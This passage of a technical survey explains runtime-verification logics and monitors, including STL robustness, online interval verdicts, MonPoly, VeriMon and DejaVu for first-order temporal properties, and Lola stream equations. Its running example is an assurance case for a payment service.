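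If time advances in whole seconds and the trace has one position per second, F[0,300] answered is the bounded "eventually" F≤300 answered, which LTL can already express with nested "next" operators. Bounded intervals therefore add no expressive power over integer time, but they make formulas much shorter. The bound 300 takes three digits in MTL and 300 nested operators in LTL, and each further digit makes the LTL formula about ten times as long. Mission-time linear temporal logic (MLTL) is a version of MTL for this discrete setting. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a monitoring method for MLTL with two kinds of observer. One gives an immediate three-valued verdict, and the other replaces it with a definite verdict after a bounded delay.

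In continuous time, there is another instant between any two, so "next" has no meaning and the translation into LTL fails. Intervals do add expressive power here. If a trace is slowed down so that every gap is twice as long, a formula without intervals keeps its truth value, but F[0,5] answered can change from true to false.

A timing rule can also require an unlimited amount of memory. For example, the rule G(alert → F[5,5] confirmed) says that a confirmation arrives exactly five minutes after each alert. Each alert has its own due time, so the monitor has to store all alerts from the last five minutes. With one position per second, 300 bits are enough. In continuous time, any number of alerts can fall within five minutes, so no fixed amount of memory is enough.

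### From a truth value to a margin

MTL formulas are built from predicates that are either true or false. Maler and Ničković proposed STL. Dawes and Bianculli explain in *Specifying Source Code and Signal-based Behaviour of Cyber-Physical System Components* that an STL predicate can compare a real-valued signal with another quantity. A signal assigns a number, such as the exposure in euros, to each moment. "Exposure stays below €50,000" becomes G(exposure < 50,000).

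An STL formula is true or false like an MTL formula, but it also has a robustness value, a signed number that says by how much the signal satisfies or violates it. The definition is recursive:

| Formula | Robustness value at time t |
|---|---|
| x > c | x(t) − c |
| ¬φ | the value of φ at t with its sign changed |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two values at t |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two values at t |
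| G[a,b] φ | the smallest value of φ from t + a to t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest value of φ from t + a to t + b |

For φ U[a,b] ψ at time t, each time t′ in the window yields the smaller of two numbers, the value of ψ at t′ and the smallest value of φ from t until t′. The robustness value is the largest of these results.

Suppose the company reads its exposure from the ledger once an hour. The predicate "exposure < 50,000" is the negation of "exposure ≥ 50,000", so its robustness value is 50,000 minus the exposure.

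| | 9:00 | 10:00 | 11:00 | 12:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | €20,000 | €35,000 | €47,000 | €44,000 |
| Margin | €30,000 | €15,000 | €3,000 | €6,000 |

With time in hours, the value of G[0,3] (exposure < 50,000) at 9:00 is the smallest margin, €3,000. The verdict would have been the same if every reading had been €2,999 higher. The margin is useful in an assurance case because it can shrink for months while the verdict remains true.

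A positive value means the formula is true, and a negative value means it is false. Conventions differ for a value of exactly zero. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, count zero as satisfied, while Zhang, An and colleagues (2023), in *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, draw no conclusion from it. An exposure of exactly €50,000 has a robustness of zero and breaks clause 2, which requires the total to stay below that amount.

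The deadline can have a margin too. If w is the age in seconds of the oldest unanswered alert, the deadline becomes w ≤ 300, and the whole of clause 2 is

G((exposure < 50,000) ∧ (w ≤ 300)).

Another option is time robustness, which Donzé and Maler introduced. It measures how far the signal would have to shift in time to change the verdict.

### Verdicts while the window is open

At 11:00 the company does not yet have the reading for 12:00, so it can't calculate the robustness value of the three-hour window. Deshmukh and colleagues instead calculate an interval that contains every value the formula could still have once the missing readings arrive. A predicate contributes its known value at past moments and the range from its lowest to its highest possible value at future moments. The rules in the table then apply to both ends of the interval, and negation also swaps the ends.

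Suppose the exposure can never exceed €200,000, so the margin lies between −€150,000 and €50,000. After the 9:00 reading, the interval runs from −€150,000 to €30,000. The next two readings lower its upper end to €15,000 and then €3,000. The 12:00 reading completes the window, and the interval narrows to the single value €3,000. If the 10:00 reading had been €52,000, the upper end would have fallen to −€2,000, and the monitor could have returned false two hours before the window closed. Similarly, it can return true as soon as the lower end is positive. Otherwise the formula is undecided, as in LTL₃. The interval covers every possible continuation, however unlikely, and predicting which one will happen requires a probabilistic model.

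How long a monitor may have to wait depends on the horizon of the formula, which follows from its structure. A predicate has horizon 0, "not" leaves the horizon unchanged, and "and" and "or" take the larger one. A temporal operator with interval [a,b] adds b. With time in minutes, the formula

G[0,60](exposure > 45,000 → F[0,10] exposure < 40,000)

has a horizon of 70, because the exposure could exceed €45,000 in the last minute of the hour and then has ten more minutes to fall.

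RTAMT, the monitoring library that Yamaguchi and colleagues developed, translates the formula into a past-time formula and waits until the end of the horizon to evaluate it. The inner part of the example becomes "if the exposure was above €45,000 ten minutes ago, it has been below €40,000 at some point since then". The translation makes monitoring simple, but the verdict always arrives ten minutes late, even if the exposure falls within one minute.

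### Memory and speed

A naive monitor for "always" would search the whole window for the smallest margin after each reading. Both RTAMT's continuous-time monitor and the interval method of Deshmukh and colleagues use a faster technique based on an algorithm by Lemire. The monitor keeps a list of margins that could still be the minimum. When a new margin arrives, the monitor deletes all larger ones from the end of the list, since they will leave the window sooner and can no longer be the minimum. It also deletes margins at the front that have left the window. The first entry is then the minimum.

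With a window of three readings and margins in thousands of euros, the list is (30), then (15), then (3), then (3, 6). If the next two margins are 20 and 25, the list becomes (3, 6, 20) and then (6, 20, 25), because the 3 has left the window. Each margin enters the list once and leaves it at most once, so the average work per reading does not depend on the window's length. The list can still grow as long as the window if the margins keep rising.

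For a formula with a finite horizon, the monitor needs to store at most about as many samples as fit into the horizon, or 4,200 for 70 minutes at one sample per second. An outer "always" without a time limit, as in clause 2, makes the horizon infinite. Deshmukh and colleagues show that bounded memory is still enough if the inner formula has a finite horizon and samples are at least a known minimum time apart. The monitor keeps the smallest value of all settled moments and keeps details only for moments whose windows are still open.

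They give similar methods for some formulas with an unbounded "eventually" inside, but the result is harder to interpret. For G F p, the calculation returns the value of p at the latest sample, as if the trace ended there, although no finite trace can decide G F p. In *MSTLO*, Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026) exclude unbounded operators from their tool, partly because the interval over all continuations is often the full range of possible values. They recommend a large finite bound instead.

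Thomsen and colleagues also measured how long the different kinds of verdict take to compute. They ran RTAMT and their own Rust library on a wave of 20,000 samples. The table gives the average time per sample in microseconds.

| Formula | Robustness value after the full horizon | True or false as early as possible | Interval | RTAMT, discrete time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x between −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 3.1 |
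| G[0,1000](x > 0.5 → F[0,100] x < 0) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 469 | 4.8 |
| (x < 0.5) U[0,1000] (x < 0) | 4.4 | 1.1 | 2,730 | 218 |

For the nested formula in the second row, an interval takes about 1,600 times as long to compute as a delayed value. One reason is that intervals often overlap, so the monitor can rarely discard one in favour of another and has to search its stored values again. The comparison with RTAMT is weaker evidence about the algorithms, because RTAMT relies more heavily on Python, which is slower than Rust. Yamaguchi and colleagues themselves measured about 0.5 milliseconds per sample in their slowest configuration, and found that their C++ version was roughly ten times as fast as the Python one.

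The slowest result in the table still allows over 360 samples per second, more than enough for a ledger that changes a few times a second. Intervals are harder to justify in a controller that samples thousands of times a second, where the early true-or-false verdict raises the alarm just as soon. In testing, intervals can save more time than they take to compute. Deshmukh and colleagues stopped simulations of car systems and student projects once the verdict was certain, which saved 10–20% of simulation time in most experiments and added less than 1% in overhead.

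### Euros and seconds in one minimum

Suppose the smallest exposure margin of the day was €3,000, and the slowest answer to an alert came after 280 seconds, 20 seconds before the deadline. The robustness value of clause 2 is the smaller number, 20. If the company records its exposure in thousands of euros instead, the exposure margin becomes 3, and so does the robustness value. The change of unit makes the exposure, not the deadline, look like the weak point. The sign is unaffected, so the true-or-false verdict is still correct, but the size of the value is meaningless because it depends on the units chosen.

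Published formulas have the same problem. Nour and Zaki (2021), in *Towards Formalization and Monitoring of Microscopic Traffic Parameters Using Temporal Logic*, describe safe braking as G((A > −7.7) ∧ (J > −9.9)), where A is acceleration in m/s² and J is jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, in m/s³. The thresholds are similar numbers, so the mismatch in units is easy to miss. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives the example of a car that must either stay below a speed of 50 for ten seconds or exceed 2,700 engine revolutions per minute within thirty. The car never goes faster than 5 and the engine never exceeds 1,000, so the margins are 45 and −1,700. The "or" takes the larger value, 45, which looks like a narrow pass next to −1,700 but is close to the largest possible speed margin, 50.

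Dividing each margin in clause 2 by its limit puts them on a common scale, giving 6% for the exposure and 6.7% for the deadline. Somebody still has to decide whether a 6% margin on one limit is about as worrying as a 6% margin on the other, and the assurance case should record that decision. The 2023 work on falsification instead divides by the range of values that a formula can take, which requires known bounds for every signal.

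*Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) applies the function tanh to each margin to map it to a value between −1 and 1. This stops a single huge margin from dominating, but tanh is almost 1 at a margin of 3, so margins of €3,000 and €6,000 would be indistinguishable unless the company scaled them down first.

Rescaling can also fail even when it brings the quantities to a similar size. Falsification is a testing method that searches for inputs with lower and lower robustness until it finds a violation. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) reports a test of the formula G[0,30](speed < 1350 ∧ rpm < 4780), with speed multiplied by ten to match the engine revolutions. The search concentrated on the rpm limit, which the system could not exceed, and missed possible violations of the speed limit.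 A search that chose which part of the formula to try to violate, and learned from the results, worked better.

### One bad value hides the others

A minimum depends only on the worst value. A day when the margin is €3,000 once and €40,000 otherwise gets the same robustness value as a day when it is always €3,000. If the exposure limit is badly broken, the value also doesn't show whether the alerts were answered on time.

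A plain average would be worse, because margins of −€10,000 and €50,000 average to €20,000, a positive number for a violated claim. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (2020) avoids this by transforming the margins first. If the smallest margin m is negative, each margin r becomes

m · exp((r − m)/m),

and the robustness value is a weighted average of the results. With m = −10,000, a second margin of 50,000 becomes about −25, and a second margin of −10,000 stays at −10,000. All terms are negative, so the average is too, and it is closer to zero when only one part of the claim fails. Multiplying all margins by the same factor multiplies the result by that factor. Changing only the seconds to minutes still distorts it, so averaging does not solve the problem of mixed units.

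With averaging, the result is no longer a distance in euros from the limit, and the monitor can't discard large margins as Lemire's algorithm does, because every margin affects the average. Early verdicts are still possible. *Robustness Measures and Monitors for Time Window Temporal Logic* (2023) adapts the interval method to a robustness value based on arithmetic and geometric means, in a related logic.

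The robustness value of an "if … then" formula can also mislead. Yamaguchi and colleagues consider the rule that whenever a request signal reaches 3, a grant signal reaches 3 within five time units. If the request signal never gets above 2, the robustness value is 1, which measures only how far the requests stayed below their threshold. If the request is 1 above its threshold and the grant falls short by 2, the value is −1, because the smallest change that would have satisfied the rule is a weaker request. RTAMT therefore also supports a version of STL that separates inputs from outputs. Its "output robustness" treats the requests as fixed, and gives infinity in the first case and −2 in the second. This value is better for an assurance case, which concerns how well the service responded to the requests it actually received.

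### Later violations and recovery

The interval method has a similar weakness over time, since the upper end of the interval can only fall. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a vehicle whose speed must stay below 10 for 100 time units. The speed exceeds 10 at time 20 and reaches 15 at time 30, so the upper end drops to −5. It stays there for the remaining 70 time units, so the monitor doesn't show that the speed is back below the limit at time 35 or that a second violation begins at time 40.

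An earlier repair resets the monitor after each violation. This separates the two violations but does not show the gradual recovery during the first. Zhang and colleagues instead calculate at each instant whether the current values help cause a violation, help cause satisfaction, or make no difference. A second version measures how far the current values are from being a cause.

Reporting which instants cause a violation adds little to a plot of the speed when the rule is a simple speed limit. It is more useful for nested formulas, such as the rule that a car going faster than 10 must start to slow down within 5 time units. In one example, the speed exceeds 10 at time 20, the violation becomes certain at time 25, and the car starts to slow down at time 30. The monitor reports the instants from 25 to 30 as causes of the violation and the ones that follow as irrelevant, so an engineer can see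 when the violation ended.

Zhang and colleagues report that their monitors do not take significantly longer than the classic one. The new output can change from "cause" to "irrelevant" and back, so it is not a final verdict. But the upper end of the classic interval equals the smallest distance from a violation cause recorded so far, so a company can use the final verdict in its assurance case and give the detailed output to its engineers.

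### What happens between samples

The hourly readings of €47,000 at 11:00 and €44,000 at 12:00 are both below the limit. But the exposure rose by €15,000 between 9:00 and 10:00. At that rate it could have climbed from €47,000 to €53,000 in 24 minutes and fallen back to €44,000 by noon. The robustness value of €3,000 is computed only from the readings, so it does not rule this out.

The continuous-time monitors in RTAMT, like those of Deshmukh and colleagues, hold each sampled value until the next sample. This is exact for exposure if the monitor receives a new value whenever the service releases a payment or a payment settles, because exposure changes only at those events. For a temperature, which changes continuously, it is an approximation.

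If the company has to keep its hourly readings, it can tighten the limit. Suppose it can show that its exposure never changes by more than €15,000 an hour. Between two readings, the exposure can then rise at most €7,500 above the higher one, because it needs half the hour to come back down. Readings of at most €42,500 therefore guarantee that the exposure never exceeds €50,000. The tighter limit causes false alarms, because some readings above €42,500 are harmless. The assurance case also has to support the new assumption about the maximum rate of change.

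### What STL cannot express

Suppose that for 30 minutes after a fraud alert, the exposure must not rise above its level at the moment of the alert. An STL predicate refers to the values of signals at one instant, so it can't compare the exposure now with the exposure at the alert. If the time between the two were fixed, the company could add a second signal that repeats the exposure with that delay, but here the time since the alert varies from 0 to 30 minutes.

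Some extensions of STL have a freeze operator, which stores the current value under a name so that a later predicate can use it. Dawes and Bianculli get a similar effect in their language SCSL with variables for moments in time. In slightly simplified notation, the rule is

for every call *a* of raise_alert, for every t in [time(a), time(a) + 30]: exposure.at(t) ≤ exposure.at(time(a)).

SCSL can also compare a signal with a program variable, for example to check that the agent's record of the exposure agrees with the ledger. Stored values make monitoring take more computation. In STL, each subformula has one value per moment, which the monitor calculates once and reuses for every window that contains the moment. With a stored value, the result also depends on when the value was stored, so the number of results can grow with the square of the number of samples in the window.

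STL also cannot express rolling averages, because its windows return only a minimum or maximum value. Stream languages are better suited to computing these averages.

STL also has difficulty describing the shape of a signal. If the agent releases a large payment, cancels it and releases it again every ten minutes, the exposure oscillates without ever reaching €50,000. An STL formula for this oscillation has to constrain the signal at many instants within each cycle, and a slightly different oscillation needs a different formula. The frequency domain represents a signal as a sum of sine waves, so a regular oscillation appears as a spike at one frequency. *On the Time and Frequency Domain Representations of Signals for CPS Specification* (Mandrioli, Yadav and Bianculli, 2026) presents Signal-Spectrum Temporal Logic (S2TL), which uses a representation of how the strength of each frequency changes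 over time. S2TL has predicates over ranges of frequencies, whereas the earlier Time-Frequency Logic had them only for individual frequencies. S2TL can also relate the frequencies of one signal to those of another.

Mandrioli and colleagues compared S2TL with existing STL templates on drone and aircraft requirements about oscillations and about how a system follows a change in its target, such as how far it overshoots. They used realistic traces and artificial traces with known correct answers. The STL versions worked only on traces where the target changed in sudden steps or stayed constant between set points. S2TL also handled gradual changes between set points, which are standard in practice. Where both languages applied, they captured the intended requirements about equally well. S2TL tolerated constant offsets and high-frequency noise much better than STL did, and random noise of all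 frequencies about equally well.

These results support S2TL for requirements on a signal's shape, but give no reason to replace STL for a plain limit such as clause 2. Telling two similar frequencies apart requires a long stretch of signal, which makes it harder to say when an oscillation began. Samples must also be frequent, since hourly readings cannot reveal a ten-minute cycle. The S2TL monitor, an extension of RTAMT, works offline on recorded traces, so the company could use it to review yesterday's exposure but not to hold back a payment.

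## First-order temporal logic for claims about particular people, objects and transactions

Clause 3 requires someone other than the requester to approve each payment the service releases. The formula for clause 1 doesn't include payment numbers, so an approval for a €40 invoice also covers a €40,000 transfer. Because the service keeps creating new payment numbers, an engineer can't list them all in advance and write a separate formula for each payment, with predicates such as *approved_17* and *released_17*.

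Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds variables and quantifiers to the timed operators of MTL. One formula can then cover every payment, including future ones.

### Variables that keep their value over time

Predicates in MFOTL have arguments. Let request(p, r) mean that person r requested payment p, approve(p, m) that person m approved it, and release(p) that the service released it. A log is a sequence of time points, each with a timestamp and a finite table of events for every predicate. Events at the same time point have no order, but time points are ordered even when they share a timestamp.

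Whether a formula is true depends on the time point and on the values of its variables:

- approve(p, m) is true at time point i if the table for *approve* at i contains the row (p, m).
- ∃m φ is true if φ is true for at least one value of m, and ∀m φ if φ is true for every value.
- P[a,b] φ is true at i if φ is true at some j ≤ i whose timestamp is at least a and at most b time units before that of i.

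A variable keeps its value when a temporal operator moves to an earlier time point, and this ties an approval to a particular release. With time in hours, clause 3 becomes

G ∀p. release(p) → ∃r ∃m. ((P request(p, r)) ∧ (P[0,24] approve(p, m)) ∧ m ≠ r).

The formula requires every released payment to have a requester r and a different person m who approved it within the 24 hours before its release. A release without any recorded request also violates the formula. The formula assumes that each payment has only one requester. If Ana and Ben both request payment 17, Ana's approval is enough, because Ben can count as the requester r.

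### How MonPoly finds the violations

MonPoly is a monitor for MFOTL that reads either a finished log or a live stream of events. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, explain that it works on the negation of the claim. For clause 3, the monitor drops the outer "always" and the quantifier ∀p and negates the rest:

release(p) ∧ ¬∃r ∃m. ((P request(p, r)) ∧ (P[0,24] approve(p, m)) ∧ m ≠ r).

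The values of p that make this formula true at a time point are the payments released in breach of the claim. The alarm can identify the payment because the monitor has dropped the quantifier.

The monitor works from the innermost subformula outwards, computing a table of the values that satisfy each one. *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2015) gives a table operation for each part of the language, and most of these are standard database operations.

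| Formula | What the monitor does |
|---|---|
| φ ∧ ψ | combines the rows of φ and ψ that agree on their shared variables (a join) |
| φ ∧ m ≠ r | deletes the rows of φ in which m and r are equal |
| φ ∧ ¬ψ | deletes the rows of φ that match a row of ψ (an antijoin) |
| φ ∨ ψ | merges the two tables |
| ∃m φ | deletes the column for m |
| P[a,b] φ | merges the tables that φ had at all time points in the window |

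For a time window, the monitor keeps a list of earlier tables with their timestamps. At each new time point, it deletes the tables that have become too old and appends the current one. For φ S ψ ("φ since ψ"), it also joins every stored table of ψ with the current table of φ, which removes the rows for which φ has just failed. If the window has no limit, the monitor keeps one merged table instead of a list.

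Here is a run on five events:

| Hour | Event | Requests so far (p, r) | Approvals in the last 24 hours (p, m) | Payments with a valid approval | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | request(17, Ana) | (17, Ana) | none | none | none |
| 1 | request(18, Ben) | (17, Ana), (18, Ben) | none | none | none |
| 2 | approve(17, Ben) | (17, Ana), (18, Ben) | (17, Ben) | 17 | none |
| 20 | release(17) | (17, Ana), (18, Ben) | (17, Ben) | 17 | none |
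| 21 | release(18) | (17, Ana), (18, Ben) | (17, Ben) | 17 | 18 |

At hour 2, joining requests and approvals gives the row (17, Ana, Ben). Ana and Ben are different people, so the monitor keeps the row, then deletes the columns for r and m, which leaves 17. At hour 21, the table for *release* contains 18, which is not among the payments with a valid approval, so the monitor reports it.

If Ben had approved payment 18 himself, the join would contain (18, Ben, Ben). The condition m ≠ r would delete that row, and the monitor would still report 18. If the service had waited until hour 27 to release payment 17, Ben's approval would have been 25 hours old and the monitor would have reported 17 as well.

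### Why MonPoly rejects some formulas

After hour 2 the table of approvals has one row, (17, Ben). The formula ¬P[0,24] approve(p, m) is true for every other pair of values, including payment numbers the service has never used, so its table would need infinitely many rows. The negation in clause 3 doesn't cause this problem because it only deletes rows from the finite table for *release*.

MonPoly therefore checks the syntax of the negated claim before it starts. The main conditions are:

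- A negation ¬ψ with free variables (variables that no quantifier binds) may appear only in combinations such as φ ∧ ¬ψ or ¬ψ S φ, where φ supplies values for all the free variables of ψ.
- Both sides of an "or" must have the same free variables.
- A comparison such as m ≠ r may only filter values that a table already supplies. An equation such as z = x + y may also compute a new value z from known values of x and y.
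- Every future operator must have an upper time limit.

The conditions on negation, "or" and comparisons are a version of what database theorists call safe range, which requires each variable to get its values from some finite table. They are stricter than necessary. For example, (x = y) S p(x, y) has only finitely many solutions, since each must come from a row of p, but Basin and colleagues' rules exclude it because x = y has infinitely many solutions on its own.

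An engineer can run into these conditions with a small change to clause 3. Suppose each alarm should name the requester as well as the payment. A natural way to write the violation is

release(p) ∧ (P request(p, r)) ∧ ¬∃m. ((P[0,24] approve(p, m)) ∧ m ≠ r).

Inside the brackets, the row (17, Ben) fits every value of r except Ben, so the table is infinite. Repeating P request(p, r) inside the brackets makes the table finite without changing the formula's meaning, because the formula already requires this condition outside the brackets. This version misses releases without a recorded request, which need a separate formula.

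MonPoly tries some rewriting itself and otherwise reports the subformula that caused the problem. Basin and colleagues give an example where it fails, the rule that a manager must approve every published report within six days. They start from "for all m, publish(r) → F[0,6] approve(m, r)" and rewrite its negation by hand as

publish(r) ∧ ¬F[0,6] ∃m. approve(m, r).

This also changes the meaning. The starting formula requires approval from every possible manager, while the English rule requires approval from only one. The rejection was useful here because it led to a second look at a quantifier that was wrong.

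Some properties are harder to express within the syntactic conditions that a monitor imposes. *A Scalable Querying Scheme for Memory-efficient Runtime Models with History* (2020) compares its method with MonPoly on only one of two properties, because the other needed a negation that MonPoly does not allow. *Relaxing safety for metric first-order temporal logic via dynamic free variables* (2022) aims to loosen these conditions.

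Future operators need a time limit for the same reason as in LTL, because no finite trace can refute an unbounded "eventually". With a limit, MonPoly delays its verdict until the window has passed. At the end of a log file, it adds an artificial time point far in the future, assuming that nothing else happens. A report published an hour before the log ends therefore counts as a violation if its approval is not in the log, although five days and 23 hours of the window remained. Users can switch this behaviour off.

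### MonPoly, VeriMon and DejaVu

*Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) describes an early version of the table method without the restriction on negation. It replaces the tables with automata, which can represent some infinite sets. Automata make monitoring significantly slower, and MonPoly uses finite tables instead.

DejaVu, the monitor described in Havelund, Peled and Ulus's *First Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs*, represents infinite sets with binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that test one bit at a time and end in 0 or 1. It numbers values in the order they arrive. With three bits, if payment 17 arrives first and payment 18 second, they become 000 and 001. If only payment 17 has an approval, the diagram for approved payments returns 1 for 000 and 0 for everything else. DejaVu negates this diagram by swapping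 the two results. The new diagram returns 1 for 001, which is payment 18, and for 010 to 111, which stand for all the payments that have not appeared yet.

At least one bit string must remain unused, because if all eight were assigned to payments with an approval, DejaVu would wrongly treat those as the only possible payments. It can add bits during the run to prevent this. The numbering also discards the size of a value, so DejaVu can check whether two people are the same but cannot efficiently check whether one amount is smaller than another.

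VeriMon uses a variant of MonPoly's algorithm and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Schneider and Traytel verified the executable monitor in Isabelle in *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2019). They also compared its output with other monitors' output on random inputs and found several errors in the optimized, unverified tools. The first VeriMon supported only part of MonPoly's language and lacked the optimizations needed to compete on speed. *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic* presents VeriMon+, which closes the gaps in expressiveness. The verified monitor has since gained regular expressions and, in *Verified First-Order Monitoring with Recursive Rules* (2022), recursive definitions.

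| | MonPoly | VeriMon+ | DejaVu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | past and bounded future, with windows | past and bounded future, with windows | past only; windows need an extension |
| Negation | restricted | restricted | unrestricted |
| Data | comparisons, arithmetic, aggregation | comparisons, arithmetic, aggregation | equality only |
| Proof | of the algorithm, on paper | of the executable monitor, by machine | of the method, on paper |

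A machine-checked proof shows that a program matches its specification, but the specification can contain mistakes. In October 2021 the developers of the verified monitor corrected how it calculates medians, probably because the definition behind the proof was wrong. Checking whether independent tools agree takes less work than a proof. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* reports that all three tools flagged the same 347 of 483 recorded attacks on AI agents.

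The published running times depend heavily on the test. Havelund and colleagues compared DejaVu with MonPoly on properties without time windows:

| Property | Events | MonPoly | DejaVu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users access a file only while logged in and while the file is open | 1,100,006 | 16.2 hours | 37 seconds |
| A program closes a file only if it is open | 1,100,004 | unfinished after 16 hours | 30 seconds |
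| Items leave a queue in the order they entered | 5,051 | 158 seconds | 195 seconds |
| Items leave a queue in the order they entered | 10,101 | 19 minutes | error |

These traces begin with a long run of logins and file openings, so the monitor has to store a lot of data before any session or file closes. That suits the decision diagrams DejaVu uses, and DejaVu's developers chose the tests. MonPoly does much better on claims with time windows. Basin and colleagues used it to check about five million synthetic withdrawals against a limit on each user's total over 31 days. It took 48 seconds, or about 10 microseconds per withdrawal, and used less than 50 MB of memory.

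DejaVu, by contrast, can slow down sharply when a property has longer time limits. Havelund and Peled (2020), in *First-Order Timed Runtime Verification Using BDDs*, extended it to timed properties, and Ulus (2026), in *Reelay*, tested the extension on logs of about a million messages. On one access property, DejaVu took 14 microseconds per message with the shortest time limit, took 99 with a longer one, and did not finish with the longest. Ulus's own tool, Reelay, which also uses decision diagrams but handles time differently, took between 5 and 7 microseconds per message in all three cases. Ulus also writes that MonPoly allows quantifiers only over finite domains, but MonPoly's developers say that the domain is infinite and only the tables have to be finite.

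Clause 3 has a 24-hour window and satisfies the conditions on negation, so MonPoly or VeriMon+ is the natural choice. DejaVu is better suited to untimed rules with large amounts of stored data.

### Memory and time windows

Unlike an LTL monitor, a first-order monitor may have to store every value it has seen. According to Basin and colleagues, MonPoly's memory use grows at worst polynomially with the length of the log so far.

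Suppose the service handles 10,000 payments a day. The window P[0,24] keeps the table of approvals at about 10,000 rows. But P request(p, r) has no time limit, so the table of requests grows to 3.65 million rows after a year, most of them for payments that settled long ago. The company could give requests a window of 30 days, which caps the table at about 300,000 rows, but a payment released on day 31 would then cause a false alarm. In the version of the formula that names the requester, the monitor would instead ignore the late release, which is more dangerous.

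Another option is to log an event closed(p) when a payment is finished and replace P request(p, r) with

¬closed(p) S request(p, r).

The monitor then deletes a request as soon as its payment closes, so the table contains only open payments. DejaVu can do some of this deletion without a change to the formula. *BDDs on the Run*, by Havelund and Peled, describes a method that detects values that can no longer affect the verdict and discards them.

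A time window limits how old the data can be, but not how much of it there is. If a faulty agent produces a million approvals in an hour, the table of approvals has a million rows. Monitoring a very large log may require several machines. In a study with Google, MonPoly's developers split a log of 26 billion events into slices and monitored them separately. For clause 3, the log is easy to split by payment number, because the monitor never needs to combine rows for different payments.

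### Counts, sums and averages

Some claims about data concern totals. Basin and colleagues extended MFOTL with aggregation operators modelled on those of the database language SQL. In slightly simplified notation, a limit of $10,000 on each user's withdrawals over 30 days is

G ∀u ∀s. [SUM a. P[0,30] (withdraw(u, a) ∧ tp(i))](s; u) → s ≤ 10,000.

The operator groups the withdrawals by user u, adds up the amounts a and calls the result s. The predicate tp(i) records the time point of each withdrawal. Without it, if Alice withdrew $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, both withdrawals would produce the row (Alice, 6000). A table contains each row only once, so the sum would be $6,000 and the monitor would miss the violation. With tp(i), the rows differ and the sum is $12,000.

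Aggregation also lets the monitor calculate the exposure in clause 2 from individual payments. If release(p, a) includes the amount a, the formula ¬settled(p) S release(p, a) gives a table of all payments the service has released that have not settled, and SUM adds up their amounts. Two payments of €500 remain separate rows because their payment numbers differ.

Groups with no rows can also cause mistakes. Suppose every approver must check at least 20 payments a month. An approver who checks none has no row in the table of counts, so a formula that selects counts below 20 misses her. The company needs a table of all approvers, so that the monitor can remove those with a count of at least 20 and report the rest.

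The monitor keeps running totals for counts and sums in each group, adding new rows and subtracting those that leave the window, so it does not have to recalculate the whole window after each event. For averages, it keeps both a sum and a count. Basin and colleagues compared their extension of MonPoly with the database PostgreSQL and with STREAM, a system for querying event streams. On the longest log for the withdrawal limit, STREAM took 14 seconds, MonPoly 48 and PostgreSQL 1,650. STREAM failed on two of the six policies, including one where users set their own limits. MonPoly took longest on a policy that limited how often a user could withdraw at least twice their 31-day average. This took 395 seconds with only a fifth as many users, because the monitor had to join every recent withdrawal with its user's average.

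MFOTL measures its windows in time, so clause 4, which counts wrong blocks among the last 1,000 payments, is awkward to express in it. Stream languages handle such calculations more directly.

### What quantification costs

Checking a formula against a finite log always terminates if the formula meets MonPoly's conditions, because each event requires a limited number of operations on finite tables. However, with n different values, a table with k columns can have nᵏ rows, so each additional variable can multiply the work by n. Deleting columns early can reduce this work. For example, (∃x p(x, y)) ∧ q(z) gives the same result as ∃x (p(x, y) ∧ q(z)), but with the first formula the monitor does not have to combine every value of x with every value of z.

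Satisfiability, the question of whether any log could make a formula true, is a harder problem, and no algorithm can decide it for every MFOTL formula. Without temporal operators, an MFOTL formula is an ordinary first-order formula about finite tables, and Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether such formulas have a finite model. Satisfiability remains undecidable under MonPoly's syntactic conditions, because it is also undecidable for database queries built from joins, unions and differences. It is decidable for LTL.

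Unlike an LTL₃ monitor, a first-order monitor therefore cannot always give the earliest possible verdict. Suppose one rule requires the service to release every payment within 24 hours of its approval, and another forbids releases for 48 hours after a fraud alert. If an alert arrives just after an approval, one of the rules will be broken. MonPoly reports nothing until the service releases the payment or the 24 hours have passed. To detect such conflicts at once, the monitor would have to determine whether any continuation satisfies both rules, which no program can do for all formulas.

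For the same reason, no tool can always determine whether two clauses of an assurance case contradict each other, whether a formula rewritten for MonPoly keeps its meaning, or whether a claim could ever fail. A claim that no log can violate would never raise an alarm, so its monitor would look the same as one checking a service that works perfectly. The company can guard against this by running each formula on short handwritten logs with known violations, such as a self-approved payment, an expired approval and an approval for a different payment.

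## Stream languages for counts, averages and rates

Clause 4 requires wrongly blocked payments to stay below 2% of the last 1,000, and this window is awkward to express in MFOTL. A stream language expresses such a rule as arithmetic on sequences of values. Its monitor can output the percentage as well as an alarm when it gets too high.

### Equations over streams

A stream is a sequence of values, one for each position in the trace. Input streams contain what the monitor observes, and an equation defines each output stream. A trigger raises an alarm whenever a given yes-or-no stream is true. The first monitoring language of this kind was Lola, which D'Angelo, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, in *LOLA*, presented in 2005. Its expressions combine constants, streams and ordinary functions such as + and ≤ with two special constructs:

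- ite(b, x, y) is x if b is true and y otherwise.
- s[k, d] is the value of the stream s at k positions after the present one, or before it if k is negative. The default d applies if that position lies outside the trace.

With one position per payment, clause 4 becomes

```
input wrong : bool
count = count[-1, 0] + ite(wrong, 1, 0) - ite(wrong[-1000, false], 1, 0)
trigger count >= 20
```

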